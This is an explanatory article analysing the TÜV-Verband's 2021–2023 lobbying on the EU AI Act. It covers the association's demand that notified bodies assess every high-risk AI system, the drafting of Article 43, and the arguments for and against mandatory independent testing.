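# TÜV-Verband's 2021 response to the European Commission's AI Act proposal

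## Who is the TÜV-Verband, and what did the Commission propose in April 2021?

The TÜV-Verband is the association of the TÜV companies, the technical inspection organisations that most Germans know from the compulsory test of their cars. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. It let most providers (the companies that develop such systems and sell them under their own name) check their own compliance. In its August 2021 response, the TÜV-Verband wanted an independent body to check every high-risk system.

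The Commission took most of the procedures for these checks from existing product-safety law, under which TÜV companies have long worked as inspectors, so the dispute is hard to follow without some knowledge of that law.

### The association and its earlier work on AI

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, roughly "technical inspection association". The companies that carry the name are separate businesses, some of them large. TÜV Rheinland reports annual revenue of more than 2.7 billion euros and a staff of 27,000 in some 50 countries. TÜV Rheinland tests installations and products, certifies management systems and trains people for a range of occupations. The TÜV-Verband represents the TÜV companies in politics. *Glückwunsch zur Mitgliedschaft im Verkehrsausschuss & Angebot zum Dialog* (Caliskan, 2025), an email sent on the association's behalf to a member of the German parliament's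 transport committee, describes work ranging from official vehicle and driving-licence tests to railway technology and cybersecurity. The law requires some of this testing, so the members have a commercial stake in where lawmakers demand it.

Older documents call the association VdTÜV. Both names were in use around the time of the proposal. A May 2021 white paper, for example, lists one contributor under "TÜV Association" and gives a contact address at vdtuev.de.

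The TÜV-Verband began working on AI before there was a draft law. It has worked with the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, on requirements for AI in transport since mid-2019, according to the BSI's overview *Artificial Intelligence*. One problem is traffic-sign recognition, which has to work in bad weather and when the camera or the sign is dirty or damaged. The TÜV-Verband announced a joint expert group with the BSI on the safety of products and applications that contain AI. The group would start with mobility, and other participants could join later.

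In October 2020 the two organisations and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin held a workshop on auditing AI systems. Fraunhofer HHI (2021) presented the resulting white paper on 6 May 2021, about two weeks after the Commission's proposal, as a contribution to the European debate on regulation. Although the organisations had an interest in AI testing, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio et al., 2021) was cautious, describing the strategies, tools and standards needed for such audits as "either under development or not ready for practical use yet". Staff of the BSI, the association and several TÜV companies helped write the paper.

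Their reasons are technical. A neural network often has more than 100 million parameters, which are set automatically during training, so an inspector cannot tell from its structure what it will do. Testers therefore feed it selected inputs and observe the outputs, but covering even a small part of the possible inputs takes considerable resources. Mathematical proof of correct behaviour works only under narrow conditions and does not scale to large networks. Berghoff and colleagues knew of no reliable protection against an attacker who adapts to the defences. They recommended starting with a few safety-critical uses, building a toolbox from the lessons of those cases, and using it to write technical guidelines and finally standards. The Commission's draft, however, depends a good deal on standards that already exist.

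Individual TÜV companies were also preparing. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder et al., 2021), a white paper published in March 2021, discusses how to work towards certifying machine-learning applications. Five of its eight authors worked at TÜV Austria and the other three at Johannes Kepler University Linz.

### How EU law checks a product before sale

The EU's common system for product safety is called the New Legislative Framework. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the AI Act's wording to a 2008 decision that is part of this framework and that legislators have since reused in many product laws. They also pointed out that the draft was unusual in putting broad concerns about fundamental rights into a structure built around product safety and the removal of trade barriers.

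Under this system, legislators write the requirements in general terms, for instance that a product must not endanger its user. The Commission then gives European standards organisations a mandate to work out the technical detail. If it accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't has to show compliance in some other way.

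Before a product is sold, it must go through a conformity assessment to establish whether it meets the requirements. For many products, the manufacturer carries out the assessment alone, a procedure that product lawyers call "Module A" and that appears in the AI Act as "internal control". For riskier products, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, which is a testing or certification organisation designated by a member state. The TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), its written answers to questions from the German parliament's digital committee, gives medical devices and lifts as examples. With either procedure, the manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the mark alone whether anyone outside the company has examined the product. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification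 number follows the mark.

The Commission set out in Articles 30 to 37 of its proposal how a testing organisation becomes a notified body for AI. The organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established and states the procedures and AI technologies in which it claims competence. Normally it attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body confirming that competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the organisation may start work if none of them objects within a month.

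Accreditation is thus the usual proof of competence, and the TÜV-Verband has since described it as a precondition for notified bodies to do their work. However, Article 31(3) of the proposal allowed an applicant without an accreditation certificate to submit other documentary evidence, which the authority would have to verify and keep under review.

A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in that system. It must carry liability insurance and have permanent access to staff who know the relevant AI technologies. The notifying authority monitors it and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status if it fails to meet its obligations. The Commission can also investigate and require the member state to act. The TÜV-Verband calls notified bodies neutral because they neither develop nor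 use the system and the state supervises them continuously. However, the provider still chooses which notified body to approach and pays it a fee.

### The proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission set out its ideas in a White Paper in February 2020 and consulted on them until June. It received 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. In April 2021 it proposed a law that would ban a few practices, impose light transparency duties on some other systems, such as chatbots, and place most of the obligations on high-risk systems.

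An AI system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), concerned AI in products and had two conditions. The system had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex II, or be such a product itself, and that law had to already require third-party assessment of the product. Software that controls a safety function in a medical device, for example, would be high-risk if the device already needed assessment by a notified body. A toy containing AI would usually not be high-risk because, as the TÜV-Verband later observed, most AI consumer products do not currently need third-party assessment.

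Annex II had two parts. Section A listed the laws of the New Legislative Framework, which cover products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Section B listed older types of legislation, including laws on cars and aviation. The AI Act would not apply directly to products covered by Section B. The EU would only have to take the Act's requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under those laws. Cars, the products the TÜV companies are best known for, were therefore largely outside the new procedures.

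The second way into the class, Article 6(2), covered stand-alone AI systems, meaning software sold for a particular use. Annex III grouped these uses into eight areas:

1. biometric identification and categorisation of people
2. management and operation of critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. access to essential private services and to public services and benefits
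6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses named under each heading counted. Point 4, for example, named software that screens job applicants. Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses within the eight areas later if they posed a comparable risk, but not to add a ninth area.

The proposal set the same requirements for every high-risk system, in Articles 9 to 15. The provider had to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Users had to be able to interpret the output, and people had to be able to oversee the system and stop it. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity had to be "appropriate", with nearly all the detail left to the standards. The rule on data was stricter, requiring training, validation and testing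 data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

Who would check all this was the subject of Article 43.

| High-risk system (2021 text) | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products under Annex II, section A | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually the notified body for that product |
| Biometric identification (Annex III, point 1), harmonised standards or common specifications applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
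| Biometric identification, standards missing or only partly applied, and no common specifications to use instead | Annex VII | A notified body |
| All other stand-alone uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Annex VI | The provider alone |

The Commission could write its own technical rules, called common specifications, where standards were missing or inadequate. The proposal also made two exceptions. Banks that supplied their own credit-scoring systems would have them assessed as part of ordinary banking supervision. If a biometric system that went through Annex VII was intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority would replace the notified body, so no commercial tester would be involved.

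Annex VI sets out the self-assessment procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark and, for a stand-alone system, registers it in an EU database. The provider must keep the documents for ten years and give them to an authority on request, but no one else has to read them before the system goes on sale.

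Under Annex VII, an outside organisation, the notified body, examines much the same things. It assesses the quality management system and, after approving it, carries out periodic audits. It also examines the AI system's technical documentation, with full access to the training and testing data. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also see the source code if it needs to and gives reasons. A system that passes receives a certificate valid for up to five years. In this draft, "third-party assessment" therefore meant first reviewing documents and data, and then testing the system directly if the provider's own tests fell short.

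For AI in products, the Commission proposed giving the product's existing notified body the same access to data and source code, provided the notifying authority had checked the body's independence and competence in AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body's assessment if it applies every relevant harmonised standard. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer could still do so only if it also applied standards or common specifications covering the AI requirements.

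Berghoff and colleagues had found no generally accepted standards for auditing AI in 2021. This mattered for biometric identification, because a provider had to go through Annex VII as long as harmonised standards and common specifications were both missing. Once they existed, it could choose to assess itself. Providers in the other seven areas, including providers of recruitment software, would assess themselves whether or not there was an agreed method for doing so.

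The Commission labelled products high-risk if they already required an outside check. It labelled stand-alone software high-risk because of its use, but required no outside check in seven of the eight areas.

Under the proposal, a system needed a new conformity assessment, by the same route, after any substantial modification, meaning a change after sale big enough to put compliance in question or alter the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider had determined in advance and documented at the first assessment did not count as substantial modifications. Under Article 43(6), the Commission could also move the uses in points 2 to 8 to the Annex VII procedure, in whole or in part, without a new law. It would first have to consider how well self-assessment was working and whether the notified bodies had enough capacity.

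The draft then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Both could amend it. That August, the TÜV-Verband published its own proposed changes.

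## What did the TÜV-Verband ask the Commission to change?

The TÜV-Verband had two main demands. It wanted a notified body to assess every high-risk AI system before sale, which meant removing self-assessment from Article 43. It also wanted the EU to re-examine the product laws in Annex II, because otherwise most consumer products containing AI would not be classed as high-risk.

The TÜV-Verband published its statement on the Commission's proposal in August 2021. It restated its position in answers to 18 written questions for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee on 26 September 2022, and referred members to the 2021 statement for more detail. The article numbers and wording below date from 2022 unless another year is given. Some of the answers concern changes made after the 2021 statement, because the committee also asked about the Czech Council presidency's compromise text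 of 15 July 2022.

### What the association accepted

The TÜV-Verband supported the law and its basic design. When the committee asked whether the EU should sort AI systems by their opportunities as well as their risks, the TÜV-Verband defended the risk classes as a necessary step under the precautionary principle. It also cited Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to ensure a high level of consumer protection. It expected the regulation to give companies, including small ones, more legal certainty, provided that everyone involved stayed in close contact over how each country applied it.

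The TÜV-Verband also welcomed the proposed European AI Board, in which national supervisory authorities would work with each other and the Commission. It wanted the Board to invite outside experts to its meetings and named notified bodies as an important partner. This would have let the association's own members, who work as testers, also give their views on how authorities apply the law.

The committee had asked about the definition of AI and about unclear terms in the draft. The Commission defined AI by a list of techniques in Annex I, including machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods. The TÜV-Verband did not object to the list. Its answer dealt only with which systems count as high-risk and who assesses them.

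### A notified body for every high-risk system

The TÜV-Verband asked the Commission to require that a notified body assess all high-risk AI systems, "including those in public services", before they go on the market. It considered outside checks particularly important for the provider's quality management system and for the technical documentation, including the quality of the data. Annex VII of the Commission's draft already set out a procedure for a notified body to examine these, and the association wanted the EU to apply it much more widely.

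Annex III of the 2021 proposal listed 21 uses of stand-alone AI. One was remote biometric identification, and the other 20 fell under points 2 to 8, where providers assessed their own systems. The TÜV-Verband's demand would have required outside assessment for all 20.

More than half of that work might not have gone to TÜV companies, though. Seven of the 20 uses concerned law enforcement and four concerned migration, asylum and border control. In 2022 the association did not ask to end the exception that made a market surveillance authority responsible for assessing systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. If the legislators had kept that exception while extending Annex VII, public authorities would have assessed most or all of those 11 uses. Commercial testers would have gained the rest, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

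Asked about people's right to know that they are dealing with AI, the TÜV-Verband said that independent third parties should confirm compliance with the transparency requirements. The Commission had proposed these requirements for systems such as chatbots, many of which are not high-risk, and had not included a conformity assessment for them. The association did not say what form the confirmation should take or whether it should come before sale.

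The TÜV-Verband also wanted the Commission to judge the combined risk of AI systems that work together, because two systems that each pose little risk may interact in a harmful way. The combination could then fall into a higher risk class and require an independent assessment. The association did not name an article to amend for this. Nor did it suggest a rule on who is responsible for a combination when the parts come from different providers, though the draft would have needed one.

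### The wording of Article 43

The TÜV-Verband's proposed amendment was narrower than its main demand. The association described self-assessment under both Article 43(1) and Article 43(2), correctly placing points 2 to 8 of Annex III under Article 43(2), and called the approach inadequate. But it proposed deleting self-assessment as a possible procedure only "in Article 43(1)(a)".

That provision applies only to biometric identification. Removing it would require every provider of a biometric system to use Annex VII, whether or not standards existed, but would change nothing for a company selling recruitment software.

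Article 43(2) of the proposal made self-assessment the only procedure for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, so deleting an option would not have been enough to bring in a notified body. The legislators would have had to rewrite the paragraph to require the Annex VII procedure instead.

The TÜV-Verband clearly intended the wider change. Its *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), recommendations for the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, expressly reject self-declaration for high-risk stand-alone systems under Annex III. It is unclear from the association's 2022 answers alone whether it had proposed suitable wording from the start. In those answers, it referred the committee to the August 2021 statement directly after asking for Article 43(1)(a) to be deleted, but did not indicate whether that statement also contained an amendment to Article 43(2).

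Read literally, a rule covering "all" high-risk systems would also have ended two arrangements that the association did not mention in 2022. One was that ordinary banking supervision would check banks' own credit-scoring systems, and the other was the option in Article 43(3) to avoid a notified body by applying standards. The association might have accepted a banking supervisor as independent enough, but it did not say.

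Article 43(6) would have allowed the Commission to extend Annex VII to points 2 to 8 later, but the TÜV-Verband wanted the obligation in the law from the beginning.

### A review of the Annex II product laws

The TÜV-Verband also objected to the condition in Article 6(1) that product law must already require third-party assessment for a product to count as high-risk, because a stricter Article 43 would not affect products outside that category. It gave an AI-based toy as an example of what the condition would exclude. Johannes Kröhnert, head of the association's Brussels office, added smart home devices in *Making AI Regulation Ambitious and Future-Proof* (2023). He contrasted these products with lifts and pressure vessels, which already need third-party assessment.

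The association's 2022 account of the rule is slightly inaccurate. It cited Article 6(1) and (2) for the third-party condition, but in the Commission's text the condition was only in Article 6(1), and Article 6(2) added the stand-alone uses. It also wrote that products outside the high-risk class would fall outside the scope of the regulation. Those products would have been exempt from the high-risk requirements, which is the substance of the association's complaint, but the bans and transparency duties could still have applied to them.

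The TÜV-Verband asked legislators to reassess the laws in Annex II with regard to the safety and performance requirements for AI-supported systems. Section A of that annex listed twelve laws adopted between 2006 and 2017, and the oldest, on machinery, was already due for replacement.

Such a review could widen the high-risk class without any change to Article 6, because the Commission had tied the class to the product laws. If toy law began to require testing of AI toys, the AI in those toys would also become high-risk, as long as it was a safety component or the toy itself counted as the AI system. But the association was asking only for a review of each product group, and legislators could still leave the laws unchanged.

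Legislators could have closed the gap more directly by deleting the third-party condition from Article 6(1), which would have made every AI safety component covered by an Annex II law high-risk at once. Combined with the demand for notified bodies, this would have required outside assessment even for products that their makers had always checked alone. The association did not propose this in 2022. The Commission could not have closed the gap by itself, because Article 7 allowed it to add uses only to Annex III.

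By July 2023 the TÜV-Verband had strengthened its request and wanted the AI Act itself to require the review.

### Accreditation, market surveillance and changes after sale

The committee also asked how all member states could apply the law in the same way. The TÜV-Verband replied that testing organisations must be equally competent everywhere, and that accreditation under Article 31(2) should be the preferred proof of competence. This was a modest request, since accreditation was already the normal route and the association did not ask to delete the alternative in Article 31(3).

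The TÜV-Verband asked for stronger market surveillance, in which national authorities look for non-compliant products already on sale. It wanted these authorities to have enough staff and money, and it wanted legislators to set uniform rules on how many spot checks they carry out, though it suggested no figure. Spot checks would matter under either version of Article 43, because a certificate issued before sale cannot cover everything that happens to a system afterwards. They would matter more under the Commission's version, where for most stand-alone systems an authority's inspection might be the first by anyone outside the company.

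Article 43(4) of the Commission's draft required a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but the Czech Council presidency had removed this requirement. The TÜV-Verband saw no good reason for the removal and wanted the requirement back, arguing that the concept was an established part of EU product law.

The association also told the committee that legislators and standards bodies would need to do more to turn ethical principles into usable test tools and methods, and that standards and test requirements should take more account of AI's social effects. Berghoff and colleagues had reached a similar view of the available tools in 2021. The association did not make its main demand conditional on this work being finished.

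### Four systems under both versions

The two versions differ least for products that TÜV companies already test and most for software such as recruitment tools. The table's last column follows the association's stated aim of having a notified body assess every high-risk system, rather than the narrower deletion it proposed in 2022.

| System | High-risk under the 2021 proposal? | Who checks it under the 2021 proposal | High-risk under the association's demands? | Who checks it under the association's demands |
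|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in a lift | Yes | A notified body, as part of the lift assessment | Yes | The same |
| AI toy | Usually not | Usually the manufacturer, under toy law only | Only if the Annex II review led to compulsory outside testing | A notified body in that case, otherwise no change |
| CV-screening software | Yes | The provider alone | Yes | A notified body |
| Remote face recognition | Yes | The provider or a notified body, depending on standards and the provider's choice | Yes | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for the police |

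Suppose the lift uses AI to detect a person in the doorway and stop the doors. The system is a safety component because someone may be hurt if it fails, and the law on lifts already requires a check by a notified body. Under the Commission's text, that body would also check the AI requirements. The association's proposal would change nothing here. AI that only decides which lift answers a call would probably not be a safety component, in which case it would not be high-risk under either the Commission's text or the association's proposal.

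The Commission named toys in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, among the products whose AI could be high-risk. It did so because toy law requires a notified body in some cases, mainly where harmonised standards do not cover a toy's hazards or the manufacturer has not followed them. Manufacturers assess most toys themselves. They would normally do the same for a talking doll that uses AI, so the doll would not count as high-risk, and the association's demand for notified bodies, which covered only high-risk systems, would not affect it. Any change for the doll would depend on the review.

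CV-screening software is high-risk under point 4 of Annex III, and Kröhnert used recruitment software as an example of stand-alone AI in 2023. The association's demand would have replaced the provider's own check with one by a notified body, which could refuse a certificate. This example also shows the drafting problem most clearly, because deleting Article 43(1)(a) alone would still have left the provider to assess its own software.

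For remote face recognition, that deletion would have worked as intended. Under the Commission's text, a company selling a system that identifies visitors to a stadium could do without a notified body once harmonised standards or common specifications existed and the company had applied them in full. Under the association's proposal, the company would always have needed a notified body.

If the same company sold the system to the police, a market surveillance authority would carry out any Annex VII assessment in either version. The Commission's text would have let the company avoid that assessment by applying the standards, and the association's deletion would have removed that option. The Commission also proposed to ban police from using real-time identification in public places except for three purposes, such as searching for a missing child, and a certificate would not have lifted that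 ban in either version.

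## Do the arguments for mandatory independent testing hold up?

In 2022 the German parliament's digital committee asked how reliable conformity assessments are when providers carry them out alone. The TÜV-Verband answered that such self-assessment is inadequate for high-risk AI. It argued that notified bodies have no conflict of interest, that providers often cannot test their products fully, that EU law already requires outside checks for riskier products, and that independent testing helps new technologies succeed. It gave no figures or cases, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

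### Neutrality and fees

A provider that assesses its own AI system has a stake in the result, whereas a notified body is testing someone else's product. If a company finds a serious fault in its recruitment software shortly before launch, it has to either delay the launch or interpret the rules generously. Under self-assessment, nobody outside the company sees it make that choice. The TÜV-Verband wrote in its 2023 recommendations that only an independent assessment could rule out such conflicts.

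This idea of independence doesn't account for the provider's financial influence. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, and can take its next product elsewhere if it finds that body too strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and re-measured a sample of their readings. Those auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution. EU notified bodies have the same incentive to be lenient, though the effect could be smaller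 in Europe because they may well work under closer supervision.

The TÜV-Verband's answer is state supervision. According to its *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt*, accreditation confirms that a body is impartial as well as competent, though the association also wants the EU to review and develop the accreditation system. In 2023 it called for the same designation rules in every member state, which would make it harder for a lenient body in one country to undercut the others. These safeguards may catch a careless body, but they do not change who pays it. An authority could assign the notified body and collect the fee, much as the researchers did in Gujarat, but the association did not ask for this in 2022 or 2023.

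TÜV companies would gain customers from the mandate. The TÜV-Verband lobbies openly, and its 2024 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act*, gives its aim as a high level of protection that builds on independent testing. The association also uses its surveys to promote its members' services. One press release, *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, reports that 79 percent of Germans fear incalculable risks from AI and announces a new TÜV certification for trustworthy AI. The demand for mandatory testing may still be right, but support from organisations that do not sell testing should count for more.

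### Skill on both sides

The association told the committee that, in its members' long experience with other products such as lifts, manufacturers often lack the skill or equipment for a complete test. This is easy to believe of a small company building a CV-screening tool from purchased components, but less obvious for a large AI developer with its own test teams. Experience with lifts also does not show that an outside inspector would test a neural network better than its manufacturer would.

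The Commission doubted that outside certifiers were ready to assess AI. In the recitals to its proposal, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces, it argued that professional certifiers had more experience in product safety and that stand-alone AI posed different risks. It therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". In the explanatory memorandum, it added that the sector was very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. It expected self-assessment to work for the time being if authorities enforced the rules firmly after sale.

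In the memorandum, the Commission estimated that providers would spend about 6,000 to 7,000 euros on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth around 170,000 euros, and another 3,000 to 7,500 euros on verification. Verification would therefore cost at most a little over 4 percent of the system's value. The memorandum gave no separate figures for a provider's own check and an outside one, so the extra cost of the association's demand cannot be calculated from it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) also raised a concern about competitiveness, noting that Europe had only a third as many AI companies per million employees as the United States.

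The testers' own publications from 2021 largely support the Commission on the question of expertise. Berghoff and colleagues, who included staff of the association, found that the tools for auditing AI were unfinished. Winter and colleagues presented an audit catalogue in TÜV Austria's white paper, but only for low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Juergens (2026) reported in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* that the TÜV AI Lab, the association's unit for AI testing, still had to work out how to recognise an AI that people can trust. But the TÜV organisations have completed a pilot of their first joint AI certification programme, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*.

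Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, shared some of the Commission's doubts but took no side on self-assessment. Bitkom (2021) found it unclear how notified bodies would become able to cover the AI requirements. It wanted notified bodies and authorities to have enough capacity in every sector so that products would not reach the market late. It also noted that the draft relied on harmonised standards that did not yet exist.

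ZVEI (2021), the German association of electrical and electronics manufacturers, was more definite. It welcomed self-assessment for most stand-alone systems and was mainly worried about repeated certification. If one company built a CE-marked AI system into a component and another built that component into a machine, outside bodies might certify the same AI at each stage. ZVEI wanted the first result to remain valid along the whole chain. It also considered the requirement for complete and error-free data impossible to meet. If so, no notified body could honestly have certified compliance. ZVEI's members would have had to pay for outside testing, so they too had a commercial interest in the outcome.

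In 2023, the TÜV-Verband gave its clearest reply to doubts about whether independent testers have the necessary skill, in a dispute over foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many purposes. Parliament wanted providers to assess these models internally, on the grounds that conformity assessment bodies lacked the expertise. The association conceded that comprehensive test tools for foundation models did not exist. But it argued that this was a problem for any assessment, including the provider's own, and that transition periods would give standards organisations and testers time to develop what was missing.

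The point about methods is fair, since a provider without a valid test cannot vouch for its system either. But it does not address Bitkom's concern about delays. If there are too few notified bodies, mandatory independent testing will delay good systems as well as bad ones. The cost would also be hardest on small companies, and TÜV-Verband itself suggested that the EU consider financial support for them.

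### Lifts, medical devices and recruitment software

The association gave three examples of products that need a notified body: medical devices, lifts and the connected products that a draft cybersecurity law, the Cyber Resilience Act, would cover. It wanted the same rule for high-risk AI because such systems can seriously endanger people, property, the environment and interests such as privacy.

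The precedent is narrower than this suggests, because manufacturers still assess many of their own products, including most toys. The draft Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission had published less than two weeks before the hearing, let the makers of most connected products do the same and required outside assessment only for certain critical ones. EU product law requires outside checks for some risky products, and legislators decide which ones case by case.

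The association's argument from consistency is stronger. The Commission's proposal classed both recruitment software and the safety systems of lifts as high-risk, but it required an outside check only for the lift systems. If the class reflects the level of risk, the Commission needs to justify treating the two differently.

One possible justification is that the harms differ. An inspector can check whether lift doors stop when someone stands between them. Recruitment software may harm women by ranking them below equally qualified men, but someone has to decide which groups to compare and what difference is acceptable before anyone can measure that harm. Bitkom also wanted legislators to think further about the limits of a product-safety approach for stand-alone AI.

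*Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021), from Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), argues that standards cannot capture subtle discrimination, because finding it takes judgement about how people collected, cleaned and combined the data. vzbv therefore did not want to leave the assessment to providers. But an outside assessment would help only if notified bodies employed people trained in data and social science. An engineer who checks the software against the same standard as the provider could miss the same discrimination.

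### Trust, sales and the polls

According to the association, independent tests drive innovation and can turn "AI made in Europe" into a promise of quality that gives companies a competitive advantage. Kröhnert supported this in 2023 with a poll in which 86 percent of Germans favoured mandatory testing of AI systems' quality and safety. He called the survey recent and representative and named the TÜV-Verband as its source, but gave no date, sample size or question wording. As he reported it, the figure concerns AI systems in general, not just high-risk ones, and he did not say who should do the testing.

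The figure may come from a survey in spring 2023. Aussiedlerbote's *One year of ChatGPT* mentions one that April, before the institute Forsa polled 1,008 people aged 16 and over for the association. Statista's *Opinions on the legal framework of the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that, for some of the association's questions that spring, respondents read statements about possible rules for AI. The published percentages combine those who "totally" and "mostly" agreed. This format tends to produce high figures, because some people agree with most statements an interviewer offers them.

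Two other TÜV-Verband surveys asked more directly about independent testing. In 2020, 85 percent said that AI systems should come to market only after independent assessors had checked their safety, while 17 percent considered the provider's own assessment sufficient. The figures total more than 100 percent, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements. In late 2024, 83 percent of about 1,000 people considered mandatory independent testing a precondition for safe and ethical AI, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany*. These consistent results suggest that most Germans like the idea. However, the association sponsored all of these surveys, and none of the reported results show whether people would still favor testing if it meant a higher price or a later launch.

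If every provider needs a certificate, including American and Chinese companies selling in the EU, no provider can use it to stand out there. European companies could still benefit if testing made customers more willing to use AI at all, or if buyers abroad valued EU approval, but TÜV-Verband offered no evidence of either. If customers prefer tested systems, providers already have a reason to pay for voluntary tests.

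A voluntary scheme does leave out the providers with the most to hide, and their failures can damage trust in everyone else's products. vzbv made a related point that some manufacturers have put the CE mark on products that did not meet the legal requirements, including a few that endangered lives. Such cases show that manufacturers can abuse self-declaration. They are also failures of enforcement, since a company prepared to misuse the mark may also ignore a duty to hire a notified body.

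### Support from outside the testing industry

Two EU data protection bodies asked for more outside assessment in June 2021, two months before the TÜV-Verband published its statement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's institutions. In their joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2021) wrote that a third-party assessment before sale "must generally be carried out for high-risk AI". The word "generally" allows exceptions, but they did not define any.

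The EDPB and EDPS supported third-party assessment mainly because nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI. They acknowledged that EU data protection law does not require it even for high-risk processing of personal data, so they were asking for more than their own field demanded. They had some stake in the outcome, though they would not have earned fees from providers. They wanted data protection authorities to become the national AI supervisors, and the EDPS, which would have acted as a notified body under the proposal, said it would need significantly more money and staff.

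In August 2021 vzbv asked for more than the TÜV-Verband later did before the committee. It wanted every high-risk system to go through the outside procedure in Annex VII before its first sale, and again whenever there were well-founded signs that the system no longer complied. It also wanted consumer, labour, human rights and environmental organisations to have the right to request an audit by a notified body, which would have to publish its findings. vzbv does not sell testing, but some of its evidence came from the testing industry. It took the 85 percent figure from the TÜV-Verband and cited TÜV Rheinland on misuse of the CE mark. It also cited a survey by BEUC, the European consumer organisation, in which about 56 percent of consumers had little trust in the authorities' ability to control AI.

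By October 2022 vzbv was asking for less. Its *Compliance with AI-rules* (2022), which draws on an expert opinion vzbv had commissioned, proposed letting providers of stand-alone high-risk systems choose whether to involve an outside body, as long as the system met all relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, outside assessment would be compulsory. This is close to the rule the Commission had proposed for biometric identification, extended to all the uses in Annex III. vzbv also wanted any provider to be able to commission an outside assessment, whatever the level of risk, with lower fees for small and medium-sized companies.

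The later position therefore does not support a mandate for every high-risk system. It also fits poorly with vzbv's argument from the year before. If standards cannot capture subtle discrimination, complying with them is a weak reason to let a provider skip an outside check.

### Documents or performance

Even an independent and competent notified body may spend most of its time reviewing paperwork. A product can be faulty even when the quality management system and the technical documentation, which the TÜV-Verband most wanted outsiders to check, are in order.

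Independent assessment failed to catch a fraud involving medical devices, one of the TÜV-Verband's examples. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or inspect business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The medical device law that the EU adopted later that year requires unannounced audits.

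Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter (2023) made a similar criticism in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They argued that the draft AI Act and the work on its standards had given up on real guarantees of how an AI system performs, and warned that an assessment procedure which creates false trust in poorly tested systems is "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". All three had contributed to TÜV Austria's white paper, and Doms worked for the company.

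They proposed making a performance test the core of every conformity assessment. For recruitment software, the provider would first have to define the system's scope, such as which jobs, languages and groups of applicants it covers. The rules would then set a minimum performance level based on the risk. Finally, the tester would run the system on cases drawn at random from that scope, independently of the development data. If 300 such cases produced no errors, the tester could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below about 1 percent. The result would hold only while the applicants resembled those in the sample.

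Annex VII of the 2021 proposal allowed tests of this kind but did not make them routine. In 2023 the association objected that Parliament and the Council wanted to restrict notified bodies' access to source code and to training and validation data. Such access helps an inspector check the documentation and look for causes of bias. A test like the one Nessler and colleagues described also needs cases that the developer has not used, and someone has to collect and label them.

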